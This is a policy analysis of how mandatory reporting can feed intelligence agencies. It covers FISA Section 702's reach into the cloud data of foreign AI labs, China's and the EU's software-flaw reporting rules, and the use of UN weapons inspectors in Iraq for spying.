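The NSA ran PRISM under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) contrasts Section 702 with ordinary surveillance under the act, for which the government must normally convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court approves the government's procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves.

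Under Section 702, US intelligence agencies may target only people who are not US persons and whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The act counts companies as persons, so both a foreign lab and its staff can be targets. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, the agencies may currently collect intelligence on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. A target only has to be likely to have information about one of these subjects and need not be suspected of anything. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

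An engineer in Lyon whose lab builds models for the French defence ministry would fit the foreign governments category fairly easily, but one whose lab sells only a shopping assistant would fit much less well, however advanced the lab's models. The published categories do not mention AI, and no public record shows whether the NSA has used the section to study foreign labs.

Once the agencies have chosen a target, they can order a provider to give them all the information, facilities or assistance they need to collect the target's communications, and to keep the collection secret. Apple lists stored photos, emails, device backups, subscriber details and connection records among the material obtainable under the act. An analyst could learn more from a lab's emails and files, which might include the budget, the results of failed experiments and the source code, than from a training-run report.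 It is less clear whether an order could cover figures that the provider produces itself, such as a cluster's power use.

Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys the provider does not have. A training run is harder to protect because chips normally have to work on unencrypted data and weights. Some newer chips keep data encrypted outside the processor, but the provider would still know how many chips the customer used and for how long.

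### The wider definition of a provider

The government can give these orders only to an "electronic communication service provider". The U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* includes any "remote computing service" in this term, and *18 U.S.C. § 2711* defines a remote computing service as computer storage or processing offered to the public. The term therefore already covered a cloud provider that rents chips to AI labs before Congress widened the definition in 2024.

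Congress widened the definition in April 2024 because the government had lost a case. In 2023 an appeals court for foreign surveillance ruled that an unnamed company did not meet the definition, and Senator Chris Van Hollen later revealed that the company was a data centre, according to The Intercept (2024). Congress added any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, but excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. A company that only supplies the building, power and cooling for another firm's AI cluster could be covered if it has access to the machines.

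The Justice Department promised to use the new power only for the type of company in the court case. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded this understanding in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), which says the number of such companies was "extremely small". The department also agreed to give Congress a classified list of these companies and to report every six months. The government has told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it has kept its promise.

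The promise limits use, but the broadly worded statute does not include it. A later administration could read the statute more broadly without Congress amending it, and a foreign customer could not check the classified list. The watchdog has also weakened. It had one member in April 2026 and published its review as a staff report because it had too few members to vote on it.

### After the April 2026 deadline

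Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it twice and then let it lapse on 12 June, but existing orders stayed in force. The surveillance court had approved new yearlong certifications on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue under them until March 2027.

Providers still have to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to follow an existing directive. In 2008, Yahoo tested a similar rule by refusing to obey a directive after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and it lost.

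In November supporters of the programme hoped to restore it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, one of those supporters, predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a rule would not help the lab in Lyon, because it would apply only to searches for Americans' communications.

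### A second route to the same provider

Suppose Congress revives the 2024 proposal and adds a strict firewall that bars BIS from showing training-run reports to any intelligence agency. The provider sends BIS its report on the lab in Lyon, and BIS shares it with no one. If the lab meets the conditions of Section 702, the NSA can still order the provider to hand over the lab's emails and files without involving BIS. The firewall covers only the report, and the provider still has the information it used to write the report.

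The firewall would still have some value, because an agency has to know whom to target. A report might reveal a lab that no analyst had heard of, along with the email addresses and telephone numbers needed to start collecting its communications. If the agency couldn't see the report, it would have to find the lab by other means. The firewall would therefore protect a small new company more than a famous one.

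American labs would gain more from a firewall than foreign labs would. The agencies may not use Section 702 to target a US person or anyone inside the United States, although they may collect an American lab's messages to a foreign target. If BIS kept the lab's reports from the agencies, they would usually need the lab's consent or an individual court order to learn what the reports contained.

The lapse of Section 702 could give the NSA more reason to ask for an exception to a firewall. If Congress does not restore the section by March 2027, the government will generally need an individual order for each foreign target whose data it wants from an American provider. A private French lab rarely qualifies as a foreign power or an agent of one, so the NSA would lose its easiest route to the lab's data. Any reports in BIS's files would then become more useful to the agency.

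### The European court rulings

The strongest foreign response to the disclosures came through the courts. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will be adequately protected there. To meet this requirement, thousands of companies relied on Safe Harbour, an agreement under which American firms promised to follow European privacy principles.

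The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. It struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, in a second case brought by Schrems. The court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent body.

In principle, these rulings affected far more than the big cloud companies. In expert testimony published by Alston & Bird, the American law professor Peter Swire argued that US courts had read "provider" to include any company that gives its employees email. A finding against Section 702 would therefore apply to almost every company with operations on both sides of the Atlantic. Customers also cannot always avoid Section 702 by choosing a European provider, because that provider may have an American branch.

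Most companies kept sending data. They switched to standard contracts, which the court had allowed on condition that the data received enough protection. Regulators were slow to enforce this condition. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers that had continued after the 2020 ruling.

The United States changed its surveillance rules to win a third data-transfer agreement with the EU. In October 2022 Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and created a review body for complaints from Europeans. The European Commission approved the new Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he appealed. The court judged the framework by the facts of 2023, so it did not consider that the American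 surveillance watchdog had since lost most of its members.

Biden's order forbids American agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but it allows them to collect the same secrets to protect national security. The US government treats leading AI models as a national-security matter, so an agency could probably justify studying a foreign AI lab's methods on that ground.

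European courts and regulators thus won concessions that individual customers had not. They had leverage because transatlantic businesses needed a lawful way to move personal data. A training-run report contains less personal data. European privacy law covers the names and telephone numbers of a lab's owners, but generally not the number of chips or the end date of a run.

### European-owned clouds

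Europe's efforts to build cloud services beyond the reach of American law grew in 2025 and 2026, but they started small. American companies held two-thirds of the worldwide cloud market, and Amazon alone held 30%, according to the EU's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). EU governments had argued for years over a certificate for secure cloud services. Early drafts would have reserved its highest level for providers immune from foreign law, but a later draft dropped that condition.

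In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not. That October the European Commission invited bids to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years, or €30 million a year, about 0.05% of Europe's cloud spending in 2024. Amazon committed €7.8 billion to a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, which is run by European staff but still owned by an American company.

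heise online's *European cloud market grows* reported in 2025 that the debate over digital sovereignty had not visibly changed market shares. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six large providers, five of them American, increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, almost twice the pace of 2024. It also noted that opposition from citizens and governments had stalled some projects in Europe and Latin America.

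The small size of European cloud providers explains much of this. TelecomTV's *Europe's cloud players are minnows on their home turf* concludes that European companies will have to settle for a niche as sovereign providers. That niche may be enough for them to take the most sensitive work, just as the German manufacturer needed to move only 3% of its spending. Customers' fear of being cut off, as well as of being spied on, could make the niche grow.

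### How far an AI lab resembles other customers

A lab that trains large models has more to lose from surveillance than most cloud customers, such as a retailer whose stock records are of little interest to the NSA. The lab's training methods and weights may interest both spies and competitors. A lab that read about the 2024 proposal would also have known that its provider was going to report on its training run, while cloud customers in 2013 could only guess whether the NSA had targeted them.

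Labs may also find it easier to move than ordinary companies, which may have hundreds of programs that depend on one provider's databases and security tools. A training run relies mainly on chips, fast links and the lab's own software, and once a run on an American cloud ends, the lab can train its next model elsewhere. The lab can leave its website and customer service with the American provider and move only its training runs, the work a safety official most wanted to know about.

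But the lab has fewer alternatives. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European cloud providers, each hold about 2% of the European market, or roughly $1.4 billion in annual cloud revenue. The Lyon lab's $167 million contract would be about 12% of that, and neither company is likely to have 20,000 linked chips idle. The contract might persuade one of them to build a cluster, but the lab would have to wait for it.

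Market shares after 2013 suggest that most foreign labs would stay with American providers as long as these have the best clusters, but the search studies and Germany's decision on Verizon suggest that users with the most sensitive work would look elsewhere. Those users matter more to safety oversight than their share of sales would indicate. If 20 foreign labs trained very large models on American clouds and three left, the providers might hardly notice, but officials would lose information on 15% of the labs they were trying to watch.

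More European capacity would make leaving easier. The European Commission plans to help fund "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, five times as many as the lab in Lyon needs. The US government would still have influence over them, because most of their chips would probably come from American companies. But the 2024 proposal would not have covered a French operator without American owners or branches unless it resold an American provider's service.

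## Mandatory reports of software flaws in China and the European Union

Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell the state about flaws in their software, and the European Union began requiring such reports in September 2026. Both say the requirement protects computer users. Defenders who learn of a flaw before the maker releases a patch (a repair) can block attacks on it or switch off the vulnerable program, but a spy with the same information can break into computers that run the program until their owners install the patch. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 raised the same conflict between protecting users and helping spies.

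### China's 2021 rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the rule together on 12 July 2021. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that provides hardware or software for networks must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. It must also repair the flaw and warn customers who need to act. A company that violates the rule faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,700 to $77,000 at the time) if it refuses to correct the violation or if the violation causes serious harm.

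Lawyers and analysts disagree about who else has to report. Duan and Xie do not list a reporting duty for network operators, the companies that run networks and information systems. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says that operators must also report within two days. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, likewise says that companies must report flaws in products they use as well as those they make.

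Independent researchers have no duty to report flaws to the state, but the rule limits whom they can tell. They may inform the product's maker, even a foreign one, but no other foreign person or organisation. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it unless the maker and the two ministries have assessed the case, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it. A researcher who wants a flaw repaired therefore has to tell the maker, which then has two days to tell the industry ministry.

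Compulsory reports go to a civilian ministry, but the rule also encourages people to report voluntarily to four state bodies. Analysts cited by Cary and Del Rosso say that one of these, the China Information Security Assessment Center, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

### From the industry ministry to the spy agency

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the compulsory reports go next. The rule requires the industry ministry to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national team that responds to cyber attacks. CNCERT runs a database of flaws. Under the database's charter, it distributes the contents to partner organisations to help them improve the security services they sell. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, an army contractor with links to the hack of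 the American health insurer Anthem; and a university centre that studies both attack and defence.

In an interview with The World (2024), Cary likened this to the United States requiring companies by law to report flaws to CISA, its civilian cyber agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to become partners in CISA's database.

The rule, the database's charter and published lists of members are strong evidence that this route exists, but the evidence that spies have used it is much weaker. Cary and Del Rosso could not trace any single report along the route or establish which users can read the reports on the ministry's platform. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking teams would be negligent to ignore the reports, which is plausible but is an inference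 from motive.

The evidence is better about an older, voluntary channel, a database of flaws run by the Ministry of State Security. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that publication of serious flaws in the database was being delayed while Chinese hackers used them. After the company published its findings, the ministry removed the historical data from the website. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government.

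The spy agency's database had 151 member companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up each member's minimums and calculated that the companies employ at least 1,190 such researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These totals assume that every member meets its quota, because the database does not publish which company submitted each flaw.

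The study found 103 companies on the industry ministry's membership lists, and 48 of them also supply the spy agency's database. Even if the ministry shared nothing with the agency, those companies could still send the same flaw to both. Section 702 similarly gives the NSA a second way to get a foreign lab's data.

The police ministry also receives the compulsory reports. According to Insurance Journal (2025), leaked chat records attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, mention a request to the ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the records for the Atlantic Council, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The records concern contest entries rather than compulsory reports, but they suggest that a private firm expected the police to have unpublished flaws and to share them.

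The rule may also help defenders. If security companies can read the reports on the platform, they can program their software to recognise an attack before a patch exists, which Cary and Del Rosso consider a significant advantage over the American system. One of the ministry's teams helps mobile app makers repair their products. An intelligence agency's access to the reports therefore does not prove that the safety purpose was a pretence.

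A drop in the number of published flaws is harder to reconcile with that purpose. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT was probably waiting for patches before it published. But if the industry ministry had passed the flaws to the makers, the makers would have released patches and the flaws would have appeared after a delay. Cary and Del Rosso therefore suspect that makers of industrial equipment were not getting the reports. Researchers might also have found or reported fewer flaws.

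### Microsoft's count of unknown flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch for it. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the previous year and that this "likely reflects" the first year of the reporting rule. Microsoft described the rule as requiring people to report a flaw to the government before telling the product's owner, but under the terms that Duan and Xie list, a researcher may tell the maker first.

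Microsoft's published figures cover attackers of every nationality. They show the number of publicly disclosed zero-days in each half-year:

| Period | Zero-days worldwide |
|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | 11 |
| January–June 2021 | 33 |
| July–December 2021 | 24 |
| January–June 2022 | 17 |

The jump came in the first half of 2021, before China had issued the rule, and the number fell in each of the next two periods. Mandiant, a security company that counts differently, found 81 exploited zero-days in 2021 and 55 in 2022. Chinese groups could have used more while everyone else used fewer, but in its passage about the rule Microsoft gave five examples instead of a yearly count for China.

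The examples fit the claim poorly. SolarWinds, an American software company, announced the first flaw in July 2021, before the rule was in force. The second, in a password tool made by the Indian company Zoho, became public on 6 September, five days after the rule took effect. A contestant revealed the third, in Microsoft's Exchange email software, at the Tianfu Cup in mid-October, and Microsoft saw attackers using it on 21 October. That is good evidence that someone passed on or copied a contest entry, but this could have happened without the reporting rule. Only the other two flaws, in a second Zoho product and in the office software Confluence, came late enough for the rule to have played a part and had no other obvious source.

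Even a clear rise in Chinese attacks after September 2021 would not prove that the rule caused it. Chinese hackers might have become more skilled, or defenders better at spotting them. Cimpanu (2022) pointed out in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year* that the products in Microsoft's examples had suffered serious flaws for years, so many attackers were already studying them. He added that a Chinese spy agency could buy a flaw from a private contractor who would keep quiet about it. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to compare the date each flaw entered the ministry's platform with the date of the first attack, but the ministry does not publish its reports.

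### The penalty on Alibaba Cloud

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation in the United States about a flaw in Log4j, a free program Apache maintains that records what other software does. The flaw was one of the most serious ever found because Log4j runs inside so many products. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December. The flaw became public the same day.

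The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. *Apache Log4j bug*, an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, noted that the ministry published no statement and that the new law "encourages" companies to notify the government first. Chen was allowed to tell Apache because Apache maintains the product. Whether Alibaba also had to tell the ministry is unclear, because it is disputed whether companies that use a product without making it have that duty. The ministry punished the company without settling that question, withdrawing official recognition instead of imposing a fine.

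*Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the suspension a warning to technology companies to put network security first. A Chinese company that read this would probably report flaws to the ministry in future, whether or not the rules required it. Like responses to the compulsory American survey of 2024, such reports would be weak evidence of whether companies trust the arrangement.

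### How foreigners responded

Foreign companies and researchers had more freedom to withhold information. TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats* describes 2022 Atlantic Council research which found that reports of flaws from China were falling while anonymous reports were rising. Researchers who feared punishment at home might well have begun to hide their names. But Cary and Del Rosso, who cite the same research, emphasise that American trade restrictions had already reduced reports from Chinese companies on a US blacklist before China's rule existed, so the rule alone cannot explain the decline.

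Some foreign makers of industrial equipment followed the rule and reported flaws in their own products. At least one told Cary and Del Rosso that it received nothing in return, even though other researchers were presumably finding flaws in its products. It also said that reports from Chinese researchers had dropped sharply. This is one unnamed company's experience, but it matches the near-disappearance of industrial flaws from CNCERT's database.

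In July 2025, Microsoft reduced what it shared with some members of a programme that gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products, so that they can protect their customers before a patch comes out. After hackers attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes the company as saying it limited access in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that members there now get a general written description instead of sample code that demonstrates the attack.

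Investigators have not publicly shown that a member leaked anything, and Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reports that Beijing denied any part in the attacks. Microsoft nevertheless based access on whether the reporting law applies to a company, so a Chinese company loses access even if it has never passed anything on. This is the clearest case of deterrence in the Chinese example, although Microsoft did not act until a major attack four years after the rule. The loss of access also made Chinese computer users less safe, because the companies that protect them now know less about coming attacks.

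### The Cyber Resilience Act

In 2021 Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers to report software flaws, said in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that the biggest danger was that other countries would copy China's requirement. Each government that did so would build up a store of unrepaired flaws that its enemies could steal. The European Commission proposed its own reporting duty in 2022, in the draft Cyber Resilience Act.

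The EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act gave manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw once attackers were exploiting it. On 3 October 2023, security experts asked the EU to reconsider in a letter published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). EFF, a digital rights group that co-signed the letter, counted 56 signatories, including experts from Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro. The letter warned that dozens of government agencies would get a live database of unpatched flaws, which they could use for intelligence or surveillance. The draft did not restrict offensive use, and according to the letter almost no member state had transparent oversight of it. The letter also warned that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it existed, so a short report could be enough for an attacker.

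The signatories wanted lawmakers to delete the duty or change it. Their changes would forbid agencies to use or share the reports "for intelligence, surveillance, or offensive purposes". Makers would report a flaw only after a patch was available, and then within 72 hours. They would not have to report a flaw that a well-meaning researcher had exploited to test it.

Lawmakers accepted the last of these requests. Under the final Act, a maker must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and did not add the ban on intelligence use. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available.

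The final Act also changed who controls a report. Under the Commission's draft, reports would have gone to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would have passed them on. Under the final Act, a maker notifies both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team through a single online platform (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The national team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Member governments had asked for national teams to receive the reports before the experts wrote their letter, so the letter was not the reason for this change.

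The European Commission says that the national team may delay sending a report to other teams "in exceptional circumstances" and on justified cybersecurity grounds, which the Commission defined further in December 2025. The team has to give ENISA its reasons. In a few especially sensitive cases, ENISA itself at first receives only basic facts about the product and the attack.

Delaying the sharing of a report answers the objection that dozens of agencies would learn of every flaw at once, but it leaves the first country's government with the report. Spies in that country who wanted to exploit the flaw would benefit from the delay, because other countries would know less about it. The team would need a cybersecurity reason for the delay, and ENISA could question that reason, but the Act does not forbid the team to show the report to its own country's intelligence service in the meantime.

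The duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a move from mostly voluntary sharing to a hard legal obligation. After three months, it is too early to judge whether companies report candidly or whether any European spy service has used the reports.

### One flaw under both rules

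Suppose a company makes factory controllers and sells them in Lyon and Shanghai. On 1 March its engineers find a flaw that nobody has exploited. The company has to report it to the Chinese industry ministry by 3 March, but doesn't yet have to report it to the EU. On 5 March the company learns that hackers are using the flaw, so its first report to the EU is due on 6 March. It releases a patch on 10 March, nine days after finding the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso give nine days as the typical interval between report and patch in 2018 and 2019.

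By the time the patch is released, Chinese officials have known about the flaw for seven days and European officials for four. If no hacker had found the flaw, European officials would not have received a mandatory report. The EU's narrower reporting requirement gives a spy agency fewer flaws, and each is less useful because at least one attacker already knows about it and defenders are looking for that attacker.

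A European report still has some intelligence value because it shows that the maker has noticed a particular hacking operation. If a member state's own spy service is running that operation, it could learn from the report that it needs to change its methods. Cary and Del Rosso made a similar point about any shared database of attacks, which foreign spies could search to learn which of their operations defenders were tracking. They advised the United States not to copy China's system. The US government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks, so collecting flaws would do little for safety and would give foreign spies something to steal.

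Taken literally, Microsoft's test for restricting early warnings now fits EU countries too, because they also require companies to report flaws to the government. In practice, though, the EU and Chinese rules differ greatly. A security firm in Munich that receives a warning about a Microsoft product doesn't have to report it under the Act, which requires makers to report only flaws in their own products. Chinese law encourages a security firm to report such a warning and may require it to.

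The Chinese case shows that sending reports to a civilian agency achieves little if that agency has to share them. The industry ministry could have followed the rule exactly, and the reports would still have become available to the Ministry of State Security two steps later, through a list of partners. A foreign lab that wanted to know who might read a training-run report would have to ask about every later recipient as well as the first. European lawmakers reduced the problem mainly by collecting less information. They did not specify what a national team may do with the reports it receives, so a company has to rely on the separation between that team and its country's intelligence services, which varies by member state.

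Neither design transfers completely to AI. A patch removes most of a flaw's value to a spy, so a law can protect users by postponing the report until the patch is ready, as the 2023 letter proposed. A similar delay would not work for training-run reports, because safety officials want them before the run starts, and the number of chips a lab owns and how efficiently it uses them remain useful to a foreign intelligence analyst long after the run ends.

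## Weapons inspectors, spies and the end of cooperation in Iraq

In January 1999 the US government admitted that United Nations weapons inspectors had helped it gather intelligence on Iraq's security forces. The inspectors had gone to Iraq to find and destroy banned weapons, and by the time of the admission Iraq had stopped letting them in. This is the best-documented case of spies using a safety inspection for their own purposes. In the inspections, unlike the reports on software flaws, an international body stood between the people who gave the information and the intelligence agencies.

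### Why the inspectors needed spies

The UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. UNSCOM looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of what they found, then monitored factories and laboratories, partly with remote cameras, to prevent Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, handled the nuclear programme. Sanctions on Iraqi oil exports were to last until the inspectors reported that Iraq had disarmed.

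UNSCOM had no satellites or codebreakers, and it borrowed many of its experts from governments. More than 40 countries assisted it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). It could not rely on Iraq's declarations: Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both inspectors and spy agencies, but considers such sharing critical to verifying arms agreements.

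In Iraq the risk was unusually high because the Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. An inspector who studied how the office moved documents before inspections would also learn about its radios and guard posts. That knowledge would help anyone who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the United States was secretly supporting Iraqis who did.

### Two eavesdropping operations

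Reporters uncovered two separate operations in early 1999. In one, UNSCOM and its helpers listened to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial receivers in 1996 and 1997, and that the recordings were delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who helped run the operation, said that his team would "dump" anything about Saddam's personal safety. But the analysts had already worked on the recordings, and UNSCOM could not control what they kept.

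The United States took control of the system in April 1998 with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, according to Ritter's account in an article archived by Global Policy Forum. By July the system was largely automatic. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the device sent its recordings by satellite to the NSA, which passed some back. American officials told reporters that Butler and his deputy received the part relevant to disarmament while the United States kept other material, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM therefore saw only what the NSA selected and could not know how much other material it had helped to collect.

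In the other operation, in 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in the equipment that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post report that Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and ordinary military traffic was unrelated to its search for banned weapons.

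The evidence is stronger for the radio operation than for the hidden antennas. The Clinton administration confirmed the radio operation, noting that UNSCOM had asked for it and that UN resolutions called for such help. Officials described any other intelligence as a byproduct, in statements that Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, called "carefully worded". The officials refused to discuss the hidden antennas, so the evidence for those comes from unnamed officials and classified documents that the Post described. Ritter made further claims, including that nine CIA officers were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* notes that he did not provide proof of everything he said. An article republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) found that newspapers disagreed about which agencies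 had taken part, and it accused France and Russia of using inspectors as spies.

It is also uncertain what Washington did with the intercepts. A White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used to bring down the Iraqi government. But Arkin (1999) reports in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that Saddam's sleeping quarters were one of the principal targets when American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998. Newspapers reported that information obtained through UNSCOM had been used to help choose targets. The choice of that building fits those reports, although the Americans may have learned about it in some other way.

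### Whether spying ended the inspections

Iraq began obstructing inspectors in 1991, five years before the first eavesdropping that officials have confirmed. The worst disputes were over presidential palaces and security offices. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to eight presidential sites, and inspectors finished their first visits on 4 April (Leklem, 1998, *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'*). The United States took over the radio operation that month.

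Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. It gave way in mid-November under threat of air strikes, but in December Butler reported that it was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them just before the bombing began on 16 December. FAIR, a press-monitoring group, has criticised a newspaper for repeatedly misreporting the withdrawal. Iraq did not expel the inspectors in December, but it refused to let them return after the strikes, as IPS's *POLITICS-IRAQ* (1999) reported.

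Iraq had already ended cooperation when the first detailed newspaper reports of spying appeared on 6 January 1999, but fear of spying could have led it to do so. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, add that almost all the obstructed visits involved palaces or the Special Security Office. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors in 1998, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and so had far less to hide from an honest inspector.

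Iraq also had reasons besides spying to obstruct the inspectors. In the early 1990s it was hiding weapons work, and it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. It also had little reason to expect a reward for cooperating. On 31 October 1998, the day Iraq banned monitoring, President Bill Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam's government. Concealment probably explains much of the obstruction up to 1995, and fear for the regime's safety explains much of it afterwards. Senior American officials did not see this change and took each refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

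### What the successor changed

In March 1999 a UN panel urged UNSCOM to employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments. The panel also wanted inspections to serve only the Security Council's resolutions. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraq's oil revenue. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments about where to look but insisted that they get nothing back except what UNMOVIC reported to the Council.

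Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, when it faced an invasion. They made more than 700 inspections in under four months and usually got in promptly, even at palaces. This is little evidence that the new rules helped, because the threat of war would have got the old commission into most sites as well. Saddam still accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003. A one-way rule also governs only what inspectors hand over. It would not have revealed an antenna hidden in a camera relay, which UNMOVIC could have found only if its own technicians had taken the equipment apart.

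### How much openness an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to answer a general question. Two states that would both save money and risk by limiting their weapons often fail to agree, even though inspections could stop either from cheating. Their explanation is that an inspection able to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack the inspected state. Call the probability that monitoring exposes cheating in time *p*. The condition for an agreement is then:

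lowest *p* that deters cheating ≤ highest *p* that is safe for the inspected state

The left side is the smallest chance of detection that deters cheating. The right side is the point beyond which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's full model runs over many rounds and allows a secret weapons programme to fail, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how the condition works.

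Suppose the inspected state gains 60 points by arming secretly if nobody notices and loses 40 if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *p*. It will comply if 40*p* is at least 60(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 points to the inspecting state, while the military secrets its inspectors learn are worth 50*p*. The inspecting state will keep its word only if 50*p* is no more than 20, so *p* can't exceed 0.4. No level of inspection meets both limits, so the agreement fails even though both states would gain from it.

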